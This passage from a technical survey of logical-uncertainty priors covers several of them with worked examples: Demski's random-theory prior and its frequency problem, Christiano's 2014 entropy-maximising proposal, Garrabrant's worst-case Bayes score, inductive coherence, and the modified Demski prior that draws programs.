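In the last row, the process has nearly always decided a, b and c before it could draw X, so three coin flips determine whether X is true, and the reader's calculation is correct. In the middle row, a comes first, and the next draw that matters is equally likely to concern X, b or c. X is then true in a third of the runs in which a is true and in half of the runs in which a is false, so the probability of a given X is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2), or 0.4.

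Christiano's example resembles the top row. The chance that 10^100 fair coins come up heads exactly 90 per cent of the time is about 2 to the power of −0.53 × 10^100. A sentence like X might have a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰ or 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is far larger. So when X is true, it is practically always because the process drew X, or something that implies X, long before it could settle all the cases one by one. The cases it settled before then were fair coin flips, and so are the short cases it settles soon afterwards.

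The reader was right that adding X as an axiom is different from conditioning on it, and that the note claims to condition on X but describes adding it as an axiom. But Hahn was also right that correct conditioning does not remove the problem, because X is itself one of the sentences that the process draws. The difference between the two operations later became a research problem. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, Demski traces this problem to the observation that the two operations give quite different results for his prior. In the three-sentence example, with a short and b and c much longer, adding X as an axiom gives a probability of 1/2 however long X is, while conditioning on X gives anything from 1/3 to 1/2.

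### Whether simple rules soften the effect

Demski was not convinced that his prior had the problem. He replied that the φ(n) are logically independent but not probabilistically independent, because the prior also gives weight to general statements about φ. Learning X eliminates every theory with a different frequency and makes the surviving ones more probable, including the theory that φ is true of exactly the numbers not divisible by 10. He expected X to raise the probability of φ noticeably even for the first number beyond the range X covers.

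This has some merit. "φ is true of every even number" is compatible with X, but "φ is false of every even number" is not, because it would make half the cases false. The two statements balance each other without X, but once X is in the theory only the first can be added, which raises the probability of φ(8) above 1/2. The figure of 0.5 comes from a pool without such statements.

However, an exact rule must enter the theory before any case that contradicts it. Suppose each draw has one chance in a million of producing the rule about multiples of 10, and one chance in a thousand of producing some φ(n) or "not φ(n)" that conflicts with the rule. The rule then enters first in only about one run in a thousand. X is much harder to exclude, because 10^99 cases can be false before any single case conflicts with it. The exact rule is far more probable than any one patternless list of truth values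 with the right frequency, but there are so many such lists that their combined probability can easily exceed the rule's. Neither Demski nor Hahn worked out the balance for the full grammar. The shortest cases should benefit least, because the process has often settled them before it draws a rule.

A reader called Manfred defended simplicity-based priors more broadly. He had in mind a prior over patterns, in which each pattern assigns a truth value to every case and simpler patterns have more weight. Conditioning this prior only on the fact that 90 per cent of the cases are true removes the patterns with other frequencies and rescales the rest. The cases then have somewhat different probabilities, all around 0.9. Manfred saw nothing wrong with these differences, because if φ is true of a single number and has a short definition, then that number has a short description too ("the number of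 which φ is true"), and it is sensible to favour numbers that are easy to describe.

That argument is good when a short rule produces the truth values. Hahn asked about a case where none does, a random sequence in which each sentence has a 90 per cent chance of being true. He wanted to know whether a reasoner that had checked the first million cases would give later ones similar probabilities, whether or not they have short descriptions. He added that simplicity priors are too complicated to analyse easily, and that participants had spent much of the workshop on their possible pitfalls. One was that these priors treat a large number with a short description very differently from a truly random one.

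A defender of the random-theory prior answered that it should not do too badly where priors over programs succeed, because it is close enough to them in the sense Demski conjectured in 2012. The prior could also use theories that set how often φ(n) is true without determining for which n. For example, a theory might introduce two new properties F and G and state that φ(n) is true exactly if F(n) or G(n) is. If F and G behave like independent coin flips, φ(n) is true three-quarters of the time, and more elaborate combinations come closer to 0.9. The defender conceded that simple cases might still end up nearer to 0.5.

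A short calculation supports the concession. Fix one n, and suppose φ(n), F(n), G(n) and their negations all have the same weight. A third of the time, the process settles φ(n) first, by a fair coin flip. Otherwise it settles F(n) or G(n) first, which leaves φ(n) with a probability of 3/4 on average. Overall, φ(n) has probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 2/3, which is less than the 3/4 that the theory was meant to provide. If the symbol numbers of F and G are one digit longer than that of φ, their sentences have an eleventh of the weight, and the probability falls to 7/13, or about 0.54. As before, the cause is that φ(n) is itself in the pool, so the process often decides it before the more informative sentences come up.

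So Hahn's objection holds for patternless sequences, which are the ones the frequency requirement is about. Where a simple rule generates the truth values, the prior may do better than 0.5, but nobody in the discussion established by how much.

### Attempts to repair the prior

One commenter suggested removing the preference for short sentences by drawing uniformly from a finite pool. This would produce the right probabilities in the 90 per cent example as long as the pool contained all the φ(n). The reply was that such a prior no longer prefers simple theories, so it can't serve as a general method of induction. The same commenter saw another flaw in the proposal, that any sentence gains an advantage merely from being in the pool.

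Manfred proposed choosing a complete assignment of truth values at random and discarding it if it conflicts with what the reasoner knows. A workshop participant objected that the result would depend heavily on which sentences are in the pool and would not converge as the pool grew. For example, if the axioms include that each of the sentences d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on implies a, then a has probability 1/2 when it is the only sentence in the pool. Adding d₁ leaves three consistent assignments, and a is true in two of them, so its probability rises to 2/3. With ten such sentences in the pool, a is true in 1,024 of the 1,025 consistent assignments, although the reasoner has only thought of more sentences. The participants had also considered drawing sentences for a while and then switching to a random assignment, but they wanted a prior that would give good answers under ordinary conditioning, without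 a special procedure for each new piece of information.

Hahn lists three ideas from the workshop and says none was polished enough to count as a complete proposal. One of them, Christiano's suggestion of maximising a quantity like entropy, belongs with his work of the following year. The idea Hahn found most promising for frequencies was to change the information instead of the prior. The reasoner would learn that a φ(n) chosen at random according to sentence weight is true with probability 90 per cent. Short sentences then count for more in the total, and long ones can no longer compensate for them as easily.

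Conditioning on such a statement forces the weighted average of the probabilities to be 0.9. Since no probability exceeds 1, sentences with a probability of 0.5 or less can have at most 20 per cent of the weight. Under the original X, they can make up at most 20 per cent of the number of sentences, so they could include every short sentence.

The new statement does not guarantee that each sentence gets a probability of 0.9. Suppose the weights of φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the reasoner learns that the true sentences have between 89 and 91 per cent of the total weight. If any of the first three were false, at least 12.5 per cent of the weight would be on false sentences, so all three must be true, and each gets a probability of 1 instead of 0.9.

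The new information also could not be stated in the language, which has no way to refer to the weight of its own sentences. Hahn thought one could add symbols for sentence weight and extend the definition of coherence so that these symbols behave correctly, but the note does not give the extra rules.

The remaining idea relies on compression. A good code can record which 100 of 1,000 sentences are false with about 465 yes-or-no answers instead of 1,000. Each answer is a sentence about the φ(n), and the answers look like fair coin flips. A process that flipped coins for these sentences and derived the φ(n) from them would get the frequency about right.

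A code for three cases at a time shows how this would work. The first question is whether all three are true. If not, two more answers pick one of four possibilities: only the first is false, only the second, only the third, or more than one. If more than one is false, two further answers pick one of the four remaining combinations. If a fair coin decides every answer, the probability that a given case is true is 1/2 + 2/8 + 1/32, or about 0.78. This is much closer to 0.9 than 0.5 is, and good codes for longer groups come closer still.

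The random-theory prior doesn't draw sentences this way. φ(1) is shorter than "φ(1), φ(2) and φ(3) are all true", so the process will usually settle φ(1) first, with a fair coin. Hahn suggested choosing groups of sentences at once, or considering how much a sentence expresses as well as its length, and hoped this would solve the problem. The note doesn't specify how to form the groups or measure expressiveness, and Hahn considered this idea less promising than the one based on sentence weight.

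## Christiano's proposal of 2014 for a reasoner with limited time

The priors of Demski and of Hutter and his co-authors give probability 1 to everything their axioms prove, however long the proof. Haim Gaifman had suggested a less demanding standard in 2004, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. His reasoner considers only a finite set of sentences, and its probabilities need to be consistent only along proofs that stay within that set. Mersenne's false belief that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime meets this standard unless the set includes a line such as 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2⁶⁷ − 1, which contradicts it.

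Paul Christiano, then a UC Berkeley student and MIRI research associate, took up the same problem in June 2014 in *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. According to MIRI, the report proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to first-order sentences and updates them on observations. The main technical difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited time, while still allowing useful inferences and correct updates.

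### Coherence inside a finite set

Six months earlier, Hahn had described one such relaxation in the note on the December 2013 workshop, which covers work by Christiano, Hahn and others. The rules of coherence apply only inside a finite set S of sentences, which contains a trivially true sentence and the negation of each of its members. The addition rule, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), applies only when S contains all the sentences involved, and a proof that two sentences are equivalent counts only if all its lines are in S. The rules therefore require a provable sentence to have probability 1 only if S contains a proof that it is equivalent to the trivially true sentence.

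These conditions require P(A) and P(not A) to add up to 1 only if S also contains "true and A" and "true and not A". Without these two sentences, a reasoner could give both A and its negation probability 0.9 and still satisfy the conditions. The examples below assume that S contains both sentences.

Short inferences still work. Suppose A and "A implies B" both have probability 1, and S contains every combination of A and B. "A implies B" is equivalent to "not (A and not B)", so P(A and not B) = 0. By the addition rule, P(A and B) = P(A) = 1, so P(B) = 1.

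The reasoner can miss longer inferences. Let A, B and C be the sentences "program 1 halts", "program 2 halts" and "program 3 halts". Program 1 halts only if program 2 does, and program 2 halts only if program 3 does, so A implies C. But suppose S contains only A, C and their combinations. Both known facts mention B, so neither is in S, and no proof inside S connects A with C. The reasoner may then give probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of A and C, including the impossible "A and not C".

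Adding B to S, along with the two implications and the combinations of all three sentences, exposes the mistake. By the addition rule,

P(A and not C) = P(A and B and not C) + P(A and not B and not C).

The first term is at most P(B and not C), which is 0 because B implies C. The second is at most P(A and not B), which is 0 because A implies B. So P(A and not C) must fall from 1/4 to 0, although the reasoner has observed nothing new about any of the programs.

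Later work by Daniel Huang relaxes coherence without choosing a set S. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) uses Jaakko Hintikka's method of breaking any first-order sentence into mutually exclusive possibilities, described to a certain depth of nested quantifiers. The weights a reasoner puts on these possibilities determine the probabilities of sentences. Huang proves that two equivalent sentences can then have different probabilities, though the reasoner still cannot assign probabilities arbitrarily. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) continues this work by treating first-order sentences as elements of a linear space.

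### Choosing the least committed distribution

Many functions usually satisfy the conditions on S. In the first version of the program example, P(A and not C) could be anything from 0 to 1. Christiano suggested at the workshop that, with computability in mind, it might be best to choose the function that maximises something like entropy. Entropy measures how far a distribution is from certainty, so the function with the most entropy adds as little as possible to what the conditions require. The relative-entropy method in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* has a similar aim, but it starts from a prior over the whole language.

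What Hahn calls a naive version of the idea maximises

−Σ w(A) P(A) log P(A),

where the sum runs over all sentences A in S and w(A) is the weight of A. The formula printed in Hahn's note lacks the minus sign, which reverses its effect. The quantity x log x is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and negative in between, so the printed formula is largest when every sentence has probability 0 or 1. With the minus sign, and with equal weights for A and "not A", the sum for those two sentences is largest when both have probability 1/2.

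The formula adds up the uncertainty about each sentence in proportion to its weight, so the equal weights that Hahn assumed in the 90 per cent example matter. "Not A" is longer than A, and if it has half the weight, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.45. This is because −x log x peaks when x is about 0.37, and the probability of the heavier sentence is pulled more strongly towards that value.

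The choice of S also affects the result. In the example of the three programs, if S covers only A and C and the reasoner knows that A implies C, three cases remain: both programs halt, only program 3 halts, or neither does. Ordinary entropy treats cases equally, so P(A) = 1/3 and P(C) = 2/3. Adding program 2 between them makes four cases, so P(A) = 1/4 and P(C) = 3/4. With 97 intermediate programs, P(A) falls to 1/100, even though the reasoner has only thought of more programs and learned nothing that bears on program 1.

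Weights on sentences can prevent this. If only A, B, C and their negations have weight, the weighted sum is largest when all three have probability 1/2, which is possible if the reasoner gives probability 1/2 to all the programs halting and 1/2 to none halting. Intermediate programs then no longer change P(A). However, the reasoner is now certain that program 1 halts if program 3 does, although it was never told this. Giving the combinations some weight as well makes it less certain, but then intermediate programs change P(A) again.

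If the weights are fixed in advance, every sentence has positive weight, and the total is finite, the probabilities converge as S grows, regardless of the order in which sentences are added. Sentences far down the list have too little weight to change the sum much, and only one coherent function on the whole language maximises it, so the functions chosen for larger and larger sets converge to that one. The weighted formula therefore meets the workshop's requirement of a stable limit, and a program can approximate the limit by computing the probabilities for successive sets.

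But a reasoner with an hour to think has to use a particular S, and the limit doesn't help it choose one. There is also no bound on how far its current probabilities are from the final ones. The results from the July 2013 workshop also apply to the limit, so it gives some true Π1 sentences probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

The formula does not fix the random-theory prior's problem with frequencies either. Suppose the reasoner knows that exactly nine of ten unrelated sentences are true, and one is short enough to have eleven times the weight of each of the others. If only these sentences and their negations have weight, the formula gives the short one a probability of about 0.56 and each of the others about 0.94. Uncertainty about the short sentence adds more to the sum, so its probability stays near 1/2, and the other nine must be higher for all ten probabilities to add up to 9.

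Hahn's favoured repair works much better here than with the random-theory prior. If the *weighted average* of the ten probabilities must be 0.9, the weighted entropy is largest when all ten are 0.9. The two ideas from the workshop can therefore be combined, provided the reasoner can treat the frequency as a constraint on its own probabilities.

### Updating, and what the method costs

In Hahn's account, a mathematician who adopts a new axiom E changes all other probabilities by Bayes' rule, so the new probability of A is P(A and E)/P(E). The reasoner can work this out only if S contains "A and E". Any connection it has missed will also be missing from the update. In the first version of the program example, the reasoner still gives a probability of 1/2 that program 3 halts after learning that program 1 has halted. Once B and the longer combinations are in S, that probability becomes 1.

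Updating can also require a larger S. To check that the new probabilities of A, "A and B" and "A and not B" add up correctly, the reasoner needs the old probabilities of each of those sentences combined with E, so a set that contains only pairs is no longer enough.

These restrictions make the calculation faster. A proof inside S can have at most as many different lines as S has sentences, so the search for proofs always ends. The conditions on P are linear equations and the weighted entropy has a single peak, so standard optimisation methods can find the best function in time that grows polynomially with the size of S. A fully consistent reasoner has to consider every combination of truth values, which for 30 basic sentences means about a billion combinations. A set with those sentences, their negations and all combinations of two has only 1,800 members, apart from a few extra sentences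 such as the trivial truth.

The smaller set misses some contradictions. For example, let x, y and z be whole numbers and suppose the reasoner believes that x + y, y + z and x + z are all odd. This is impossible, because three odd numbers have an odd sum, but these three add up to twice x + y + z, which is even. The rules for pairs still allow it. The reasoner can give each number probability 1/2 of being even, and for each pair give probability 1/2 to "the first is even and the second is odd" and 1/2 to the reverse. These probabilities satisfy the addition rule for every pair. The addition rule exposes the contradiction only if S contains combinations of all three sentences "x is even", "y is even" and "z is even", since each of the eight combinations makes two of the numbers both even or both odd, and their sum would then be even.

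### Observations as evidence for mathematics

Christiano also used the framework to explain how anyone comes to know abstract mathematical facts. According to MIRI's summary, the report treats a mathematical theory as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so that observations can be evidence about the theory. In statistics, a hidden variable is not observed directly but explains why observed variables are correlated. The laws of arithmetic could be the hidden variable for a reasoner that sees several calculators agree about a product.

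Suppose L is a general law about whole numbers, and H is the claim that L has no counterexample below 10¹⁸. The reasoner gives L probability 0.3 and H probability 0.5. A computer searches the whole range and reports no counterexample. The probability of this report is 0.99 if H is true and, because of faults in the program, 0.05 if H is false. Its overall probability before the search was therefore 0.495 + 0.025 = 0.52. After seeing the report, the reasoner should raise the probability of H to 0.495/0.52, or about 0.95, and that of L to 0.297/0.52, or about 0.57.

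A prior that is coherent with respect to PA cannot make this update. PA settles H by calculation, so H has probability 0 or 1 before the computer starts, and the computer's report is evidence only about the computer. For a reasoner whose S does not contain the calculation, the report is also evidence about numbers. Hutter's reasoner loses all doubt about arithmetic once it accepts the axioms, whereas Christiano's can accept them and still learn about arithmetic from the computer.

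Christiano had worked before on a reasoner's beliefs about its own probabilities, in a 2013 draft on the definability of truth in probabilistic logic with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The draft proves that some coherent function P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b" whenever that sentence is true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents this result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) is below 1/2. If P(G) were below 1/2, P would give probability 1 to that fact and hence to G. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would give probability 1 to that fact and hence probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. P then gives probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, but probability 1/2 to its being below 1/2. The proof uses a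 fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that such a function exists but gives no way to compute it. The 2014 report put the algorithm first and left reflection for later.

### Garrabrant's worst-case score

Scott Garrabrant arrived at a closely related prior by asking how to choose a model of an incomplete theory at random. The answer appeared on LessWrong in 2014, and Garrabrant later republished it as *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*. The reasoner assigns a probability P(A) to every sentence A, and an adversary then picks a model of the theory. Each sentence has a weight w(A), and the weights add up to 1. A sentence adds w(A) log₂ P(A) to the reasoner's score if it is true in that model, and w(A) log₂(1 − P(A)) if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and a reasoner that assigns 1/2 to every sentence scores −1 in every model. Garrabrant's prior is the probability assignment whose worst score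 over all models is as high as possible.

Exactly one function achieves this. If two functions tied for the best worst-case score, one could combine them by taking the geometric mean of their odds for each sentence. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 are odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, which combine to 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3. The combined function scores higher than the average of the two originals whether the sentence is true (log 2/3 is higher than the average of log 0.5 and log 0.8) or false (log 1/3 is higher than the average of log 0.5 and log 0.2), so neither original function was the best.

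The winning function is also coherent, although the definition doesn't require it. Suppose A, "A and B" and "A and not B" all have probability 1/2 and equal weight. The probabilities of the last two should add up to that of the first, but they add up to 1. Garrabrant's correction doubles the odds of A and halves the odds of the other two, which gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If A is true, exactly one of the two conjunctions is true. If A is false, all three sentences are false. In both cases the total score for the three rises from −3 to about −2.75 times the weight. A correction of this kind raises the score of any function that breaks the addition rule, by the same amount in every model, so such a function cannot be the best.

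This also gives a measure of incoherence, which is the largest amount by which a reasoner could improve its score in all models at once. It is 0 exactly when the function is coherent. Garrabrant suggested this measure because, in practice, one has to work with incoherent probabilities that only approach coherent ones.

If every sentence has the same weight as its negation, Garrabrant's prior is the same function as the limit of Christiano's weighted entropy. The link comes from game theory, where the result of a game like this one doesn't depend on whether the reasoner or the adversary commits first, provided the adversary may choose a model at random. If the adversary announces its distribution first, the reasoner does best by adopting it, and its expected loss is then the weighted entropy of that distribution. The adversary therefore picks the distribution with the highest weighted entropy,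 which is the one Christiano's formula selects.

The prior differs from Demski's. Suppose exactly one of three sentences A, B and C is true, A has twice the weight of either B or C, and each sentence has the same weight as its negation. The table compares four ways of assigning probabilities.

| Method | P(A) | P(B) and P(C) | Score if A is true | Score if B or C is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for everything | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
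| Equal thirds | 0.333 | 0.333 | −1.08 | −0.83 |
| Random-theory prior | 0.375 | 0.313 | −0.98 | −0.89 |
| Best worst-case score | 0.397 | 0.302 | −0.93 | −0.93 |

Equal thirds have a lower worst score than the incoherent halves because they do badly on A, the sentence that counts most. Garrabrant's prior has the same score in every case. This is true for any finite language, and Garrabrant conjectured that it is also true for infinite ones.

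Every sentence with a model has a positive probability under this prior, since otherwise the adversary could pick that model and make the score minus infinity. That includes the sentence K, which implies every instance of a general law but denies the law itself, so the law stays below certainty here too. The proof guarantees only that a sentence of weight w has a probability of at least 2 to the power of −1/w. For a 40-bit sentence this is 2 to the power of about minus a trillion, far below the minimum of one in a trillion sought at the December workshop. Garrabrant did not think this prior was nearly as good as Demski's original prior or a modified version of Demski's.

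### Beliefs before the proof arrives

In "Logical Induction", Garrabrant and colleagues group Christiano's report with Demski's prior and a 1967 proposal by the philosopher Ian Hacking. They describe these approaches as requiring P(A) to be at most P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. They object that this leaves open what the reasoner should believe until then.

Maximum entropy does not always give good probabilities. If S contains "N is prime" for some number N near 10¹⁰⁰ and nothing else that bears on it, the formula gives that sentence probability 1/2. A mathematician would start at about 1 in 230. The reasoner could reach that figure if S also contained the density of the primes and a way to apply it to N, but choosing those sentences takes much of the judgement that the prior was supposed to provide. In January 2015, seven months after Christiano's report, Nate Soares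 and Benja Fallenstein wrote in a MIRI technical report that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet existed.

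## The revised prior that draws programs instead of sentences

An approximable prior can converge to sensible probabilities and still give useless ones to every sentence whose proof has not yet been found. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant changed the random-theory prior to address this problem. Their version draws whole programs at random instead of single sentences, and its estimates begin to reflect logical relations between sentences long before a search could find the proofs.

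### Why convergence is not enough

Let dₙ be the digit of π at position 10 to the power of 10ⁿ, so that d₂ is the 10^100th digit. Now take three sentences for each n:

- Aₙ: dₙ is 0, 1, 2 or 3.
- Bₙ: dₙ is 4, 5 or 6.
- Cₙ: dₙ is 7, 8 or 9.

Exactly one sentence in each triple is true, and anyone can see this without computing a digit.

Any program that approximates a coherent prior can be altered so that, at stage n, it gives probability 1 to all three sentences in the nth triple and in every later one, while its other estimates stay the same. The change affects each sentence at only finitely many stages (A₅, for example, only at stages 1 to 5), so every limit is unchanged and the altered program still approximates a coherent prior. Yet at every stage there are infinitely many triples whose probabilities add up to 3.

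It doesn't help to require that every theorem with a proof of up to n lines gets probability 1 at stage n. The proofs that settle A₅, B₅ and C₅ are far longer than five lines, so the rule doesn't determine their probabilities.

A better test has to get harder as the program gets more time. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the introduction to a series of forum posts from 2015, points out that any program that searches all proofs will eventually be right about every provable or refutable sentence. It therefore proposes judging a program on an infinite sequence of sentences, by the estimate it gives for the nth sentence at stage n.

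### Inductive coherence

The resulting requirement was first called uniform coherence. Garrabrant (2015) proposed a definition in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* on 14 August 2015 and replaced it nine days later. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) adopted the version below in *Uniform Coherence*. They later retitled the paper *Inductive Coherence*, and the requirement has kept that name.

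Let Mₙ(A) be a program's estimate for the sentence A at stage n. A sequence of sentences is quickly computable if some program prints all of them in order and reaches the nth within a number of steps that is polynomial in n. The estimates are inductively coherent with respect to a theory such as PA if they meet three conditions:

1. Mₙ(0 = 1) tends to 0.
2. Mₙ(Aₙ) converges whenever A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are quickly computable and the theory proves that each Aₙ implies Aₙ₊₁.
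3. Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and the theory proves, for each n, that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true.

The altered program fails the third condition because its sum for the nth triple at stage n is always 3. The condition applies even if the shortest proofs that exactly one sentence in the nth triple is true grow faster than exponentially with n, because a fast program only has to write the sentences down, not prove anything about them.

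The conditions also cover patterns that are not listed explicitly. If every Aₙ is provable, adding two copies of "0 = 1" completes the triple, and the third condition then makes Mₙ(Aₙ) tend to 1. If Aₙ and Bₙ are provably equivalent, then exactly one of Aₙ, "not Aₙ" and "0 = 1" is true, and so is exactly one of Bₙ, "not Aₙ" and "0 = 1". Subtracting one sum from the other shows that the difference between the estimates for Aₙ and Bₙ tends to 0. The method extends to larger groups, such as four sentences A, B, C and D of which exactly one is true. Adding the sums for "A, B, (C or D)" and "C, D, neither C nor D" and subtracting the sum for "(C or D), neither C nor D" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

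A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is also quickly computable. The second condition therefore makes the estimates for each sentence converge, and the third makes the limits coherent. For the addition rule, the triple is "A and B", "A and not B" and "not A".

An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) asked why anyone should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. Such sequences are needed to handle infinite lists of mutually exclusive sentences. Let Aₙ be the sentence that the smallest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has exactly n digits. At most one Aₙ is true, so the estimate for Aₙ at stage n should tend to 0.

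To prove it, let Dₙ be "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ". Each Dₙ implies the next, so Mₙ(Dₙ) converges to some number p, and the estimate for "not Dₙ" tends to 1 − p. Exactly one of Dₙ₋₁, Aₙ and "not Dₙ" is true, so if the estimate for Dₙ₋₁ at stage n also tends to p, the estimate for Aₙ tends to 0. The published proof assumes that the estimate for Dₙ₋₁ tends to p, but this is easy to show. The sequence that uses Dₙ at even stages and Dₙ₋₁ at odd stages also meets the second condition, so its estimates have a single limit, which must be p. Swapping odd and even covers the remaining stages.

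### Each case without the general law

Garrabrant's example uses the consistency of PA. Let Aₙ be the sentence that no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. PA proves each of these sentences, so an inductively coherent program must give Aₙ a probability near 1 at stage n once n is large.

A reader worried that this would force the program to believe every true Π1 sentence and therefore, by Sawin and Demski's theorem, to disbelieve some other truths. The reply was that the estimates for the individual cases must tend to 1, but the probability of "for all n, Aₙ" can stay below 1 by a fixed amount. It must do so for some true sentences of this form, as it must under every approximable coherent prior.

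### Drawing whole programs

The revised prior builds a random theory like this:

1. Start with the axioms of a theory such as PA, or with none.
2. Feed an endless series of coin flips to a universal computer, and read its output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite.
3. If the whole list is consistent with everything kept so far, keep all of it. Otherwise discard all of it.
4. Go back to step 2, and never stop.

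The probability of a sentence is the chance that it enters the theory. Suppose the theory already contains "not A(7)" and the next program prints A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on forever. The process then rejects the entire list, including A(0), which would have been acceptable on its own.

In 2012 Demski mentioned that a program-based process could generate the random sentences, but thought it needlessly complicated. Even with that change, his process would have accepted or rejected the sentences one at a time.

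The revised prior is coherent for the same reason as the original, and it has a similar lower bound on probabilities. If a k-bit program prints only the sentence A, and A is consistent with the axioms, then the first draw produces A with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ.

A short program can print infinitely many sentences, such as all the induction axioms of PA, so a process that starts without axioms can adopt them in a single draw. Demski's prior, as he defined it, also gives these axioms a positive joint probability. Its language has an unlimited supply of predicates, and one of them can stand for "is true". A single sentence can then state that this predicate behaves like truth for arithmetical formulas and that all such formulas obey induction. That sentence has a positive weight, and every induction axiom follows from it. This contradicts Soares (2016), who in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy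 Project's Anonymized Reviews* presents the induction axioms as the standard example of an advantage over Demski's prior, on the grounds that Demski's prior treats them independently and so gives them a joint probability of zero.

Drawing programs instead of sentences improves the comparison with Solomonoff's prior M because it avoids the overhead of describing computations in logic. That overhead is why Demski conjectured only exponential dominance for his original prior. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* adds to PA a new predicate S whose truth values represent a sequence of bits. A program that simulates Solomonoff's universal computer and prints S(n) or "not S(n)" for each bit of output needs only a fixed number of extra bits, so the revised prior dominates M multiplicatively.

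M does not dominate the revised prior in return. One program prints, for every sentence A of arithmetic, "S holds of A's number exactly if A". Any sequence that fits this list encodes a complete consistent extension of PA. The revised prior gives the set of such sequences a positive probability, but M gives it probability zero because no program with access to coin flips has a positive chance of printing one.

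### The approximation, step by step

No program can carry out step 3 exactly. The approximation in the paper replaces it with a limited search. At stage n it works as follows:

1. Begin with the first n axioms.
2. Flip coins to produce 2ⁿ strings of 2ⁿ bits each.
3. Run the universal computer on each string for 2ⁿ steps, which gives 2ⁿ finite lists of sentences.
4. Go through the lists in order. Add a list if the enlarged set passes a consistency check, and otherwise drop the whole list.
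5. Repeat this for every possible outcome of the coin flips. The estimate for A is the share of outcomes in which A ends up in the set.

The consistency check rejects any set from which a proof of length up to 2ⁿ derives a contradiction. It also has to prevent the deadlock that could stall Demski's program of 2012. If the check rejects a set with A added and also with "not A" added, it must reject the set itself, along with every larger set. (The printed procedure calls itself in a circle at this point. A program can avoid this by first marking the sets with short proofs of contradiction, then marking the sets that this rule condemns, until nothing changes.)

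*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* states these demands as three assumptions about the proof checker. It must eventually find every contradiction, quickly detect those that can be found using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and follow the rule against deadlock. The estimates converge to the right limits if the first assumption holds, and the other two are included to obtain inductive coherence.

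### Why the estimates respect the triples

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: The Modified Demski Prior Is Uniformly Coherent* credits the proof mainly to Fallenstein. The proof uses a program W that prints "exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

W has a fixed length, say 100 bits, so each draw has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing it. By stage 103 there are 2¹⁰³ draws, so W appears eight times on average, and the chance that it never appears is about 1 in 3,000.

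W must also be accepted. Everything it prints is a theorem, so it cannot conflict with any set that is consistent with the axioms. It can be rejected only if the lists drawn before it contain contradictions that the check has not yet found. But W almost certainly appears within some fixed number of draws, and the contradictions among the earlier lists all have finite proofs. Once n is large enough, the check finds those proofs, removes the lists responsible, and accepts W. From then on, the sentence "exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true" is in the set at stage n, even if its shortest proof is too long for the search to find.

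A program that prints only Aₙ needs a fixed part plus about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n. If the fixed part is 100 bits, such a program appears about 60,000 times among the draws at stage 130. The same is true for "not Aₙ" and for Bₙ, Cₙ and their negations. Because of the rule against deadlock, the set ends up with exactly one of Aₙ and "not Aₙ", and likewise for Bₙ and Cₙ. Since the check detects simple contradictions, the sentence from W then allows only the combinations in which exactly one of the three is true. Nearly every outcome of the coin flips therefore contributes to exactly one of the three estimates, so the sum of the estimates tends to 1.

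For the second condition, suppose each Aₙ implies the next. In any complete theory, either the sentences are false up to some point and true from then on, or they are all false. For each possible switching point there is a program that prints the matching list of negations followed by affirmations, and one more program prints only negations. Whichever program fits the random theory is eventually drawn and accepted. The estimate for Aₙ therefore converges to the probability that the sentences become true at some point. (The forum post gives the values for the two cases the wrong way round, but its conclusion is correct.)

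### Why single sentences do not give the same proof

Demski's original process can also state an infinite pattern by drawing a single sentence, "every sentence that W prints is true". *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains why this is not enough.

Suppose W now prints Garrabrant's sentences about PA, each of which states that no proof with up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. The original process might first draw "W prints at least one false sentence" and keep it, because PA cannot refute it. The process must then permanently reject the general sentence that W prints only true sentences, so the run has no rule that covers the individual cases. At stage n, it may still accept the false claim that some proof with up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, until its search is long enough to refute that claim.

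The revised process can also draw "W prints at least one false sentence", but this does not exclude W. W prints one sentence for each ordinary number, and the theory can contain all of these sentences along with the claim that W prints a false one at some non-standard number. A list can exclude W only if it contradicts some finite set of the sentences W actually prints, and no consistent list can do this when those sentences are theorems.

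Both priors give each of these theorems probability 1 in the limit, so the advantage lies in the approximation. The argument shows only that Fallenstein's proof does not apply to Demski's original approximation, not that this approximation violates inductive coherence.

### The cost of the guarantee

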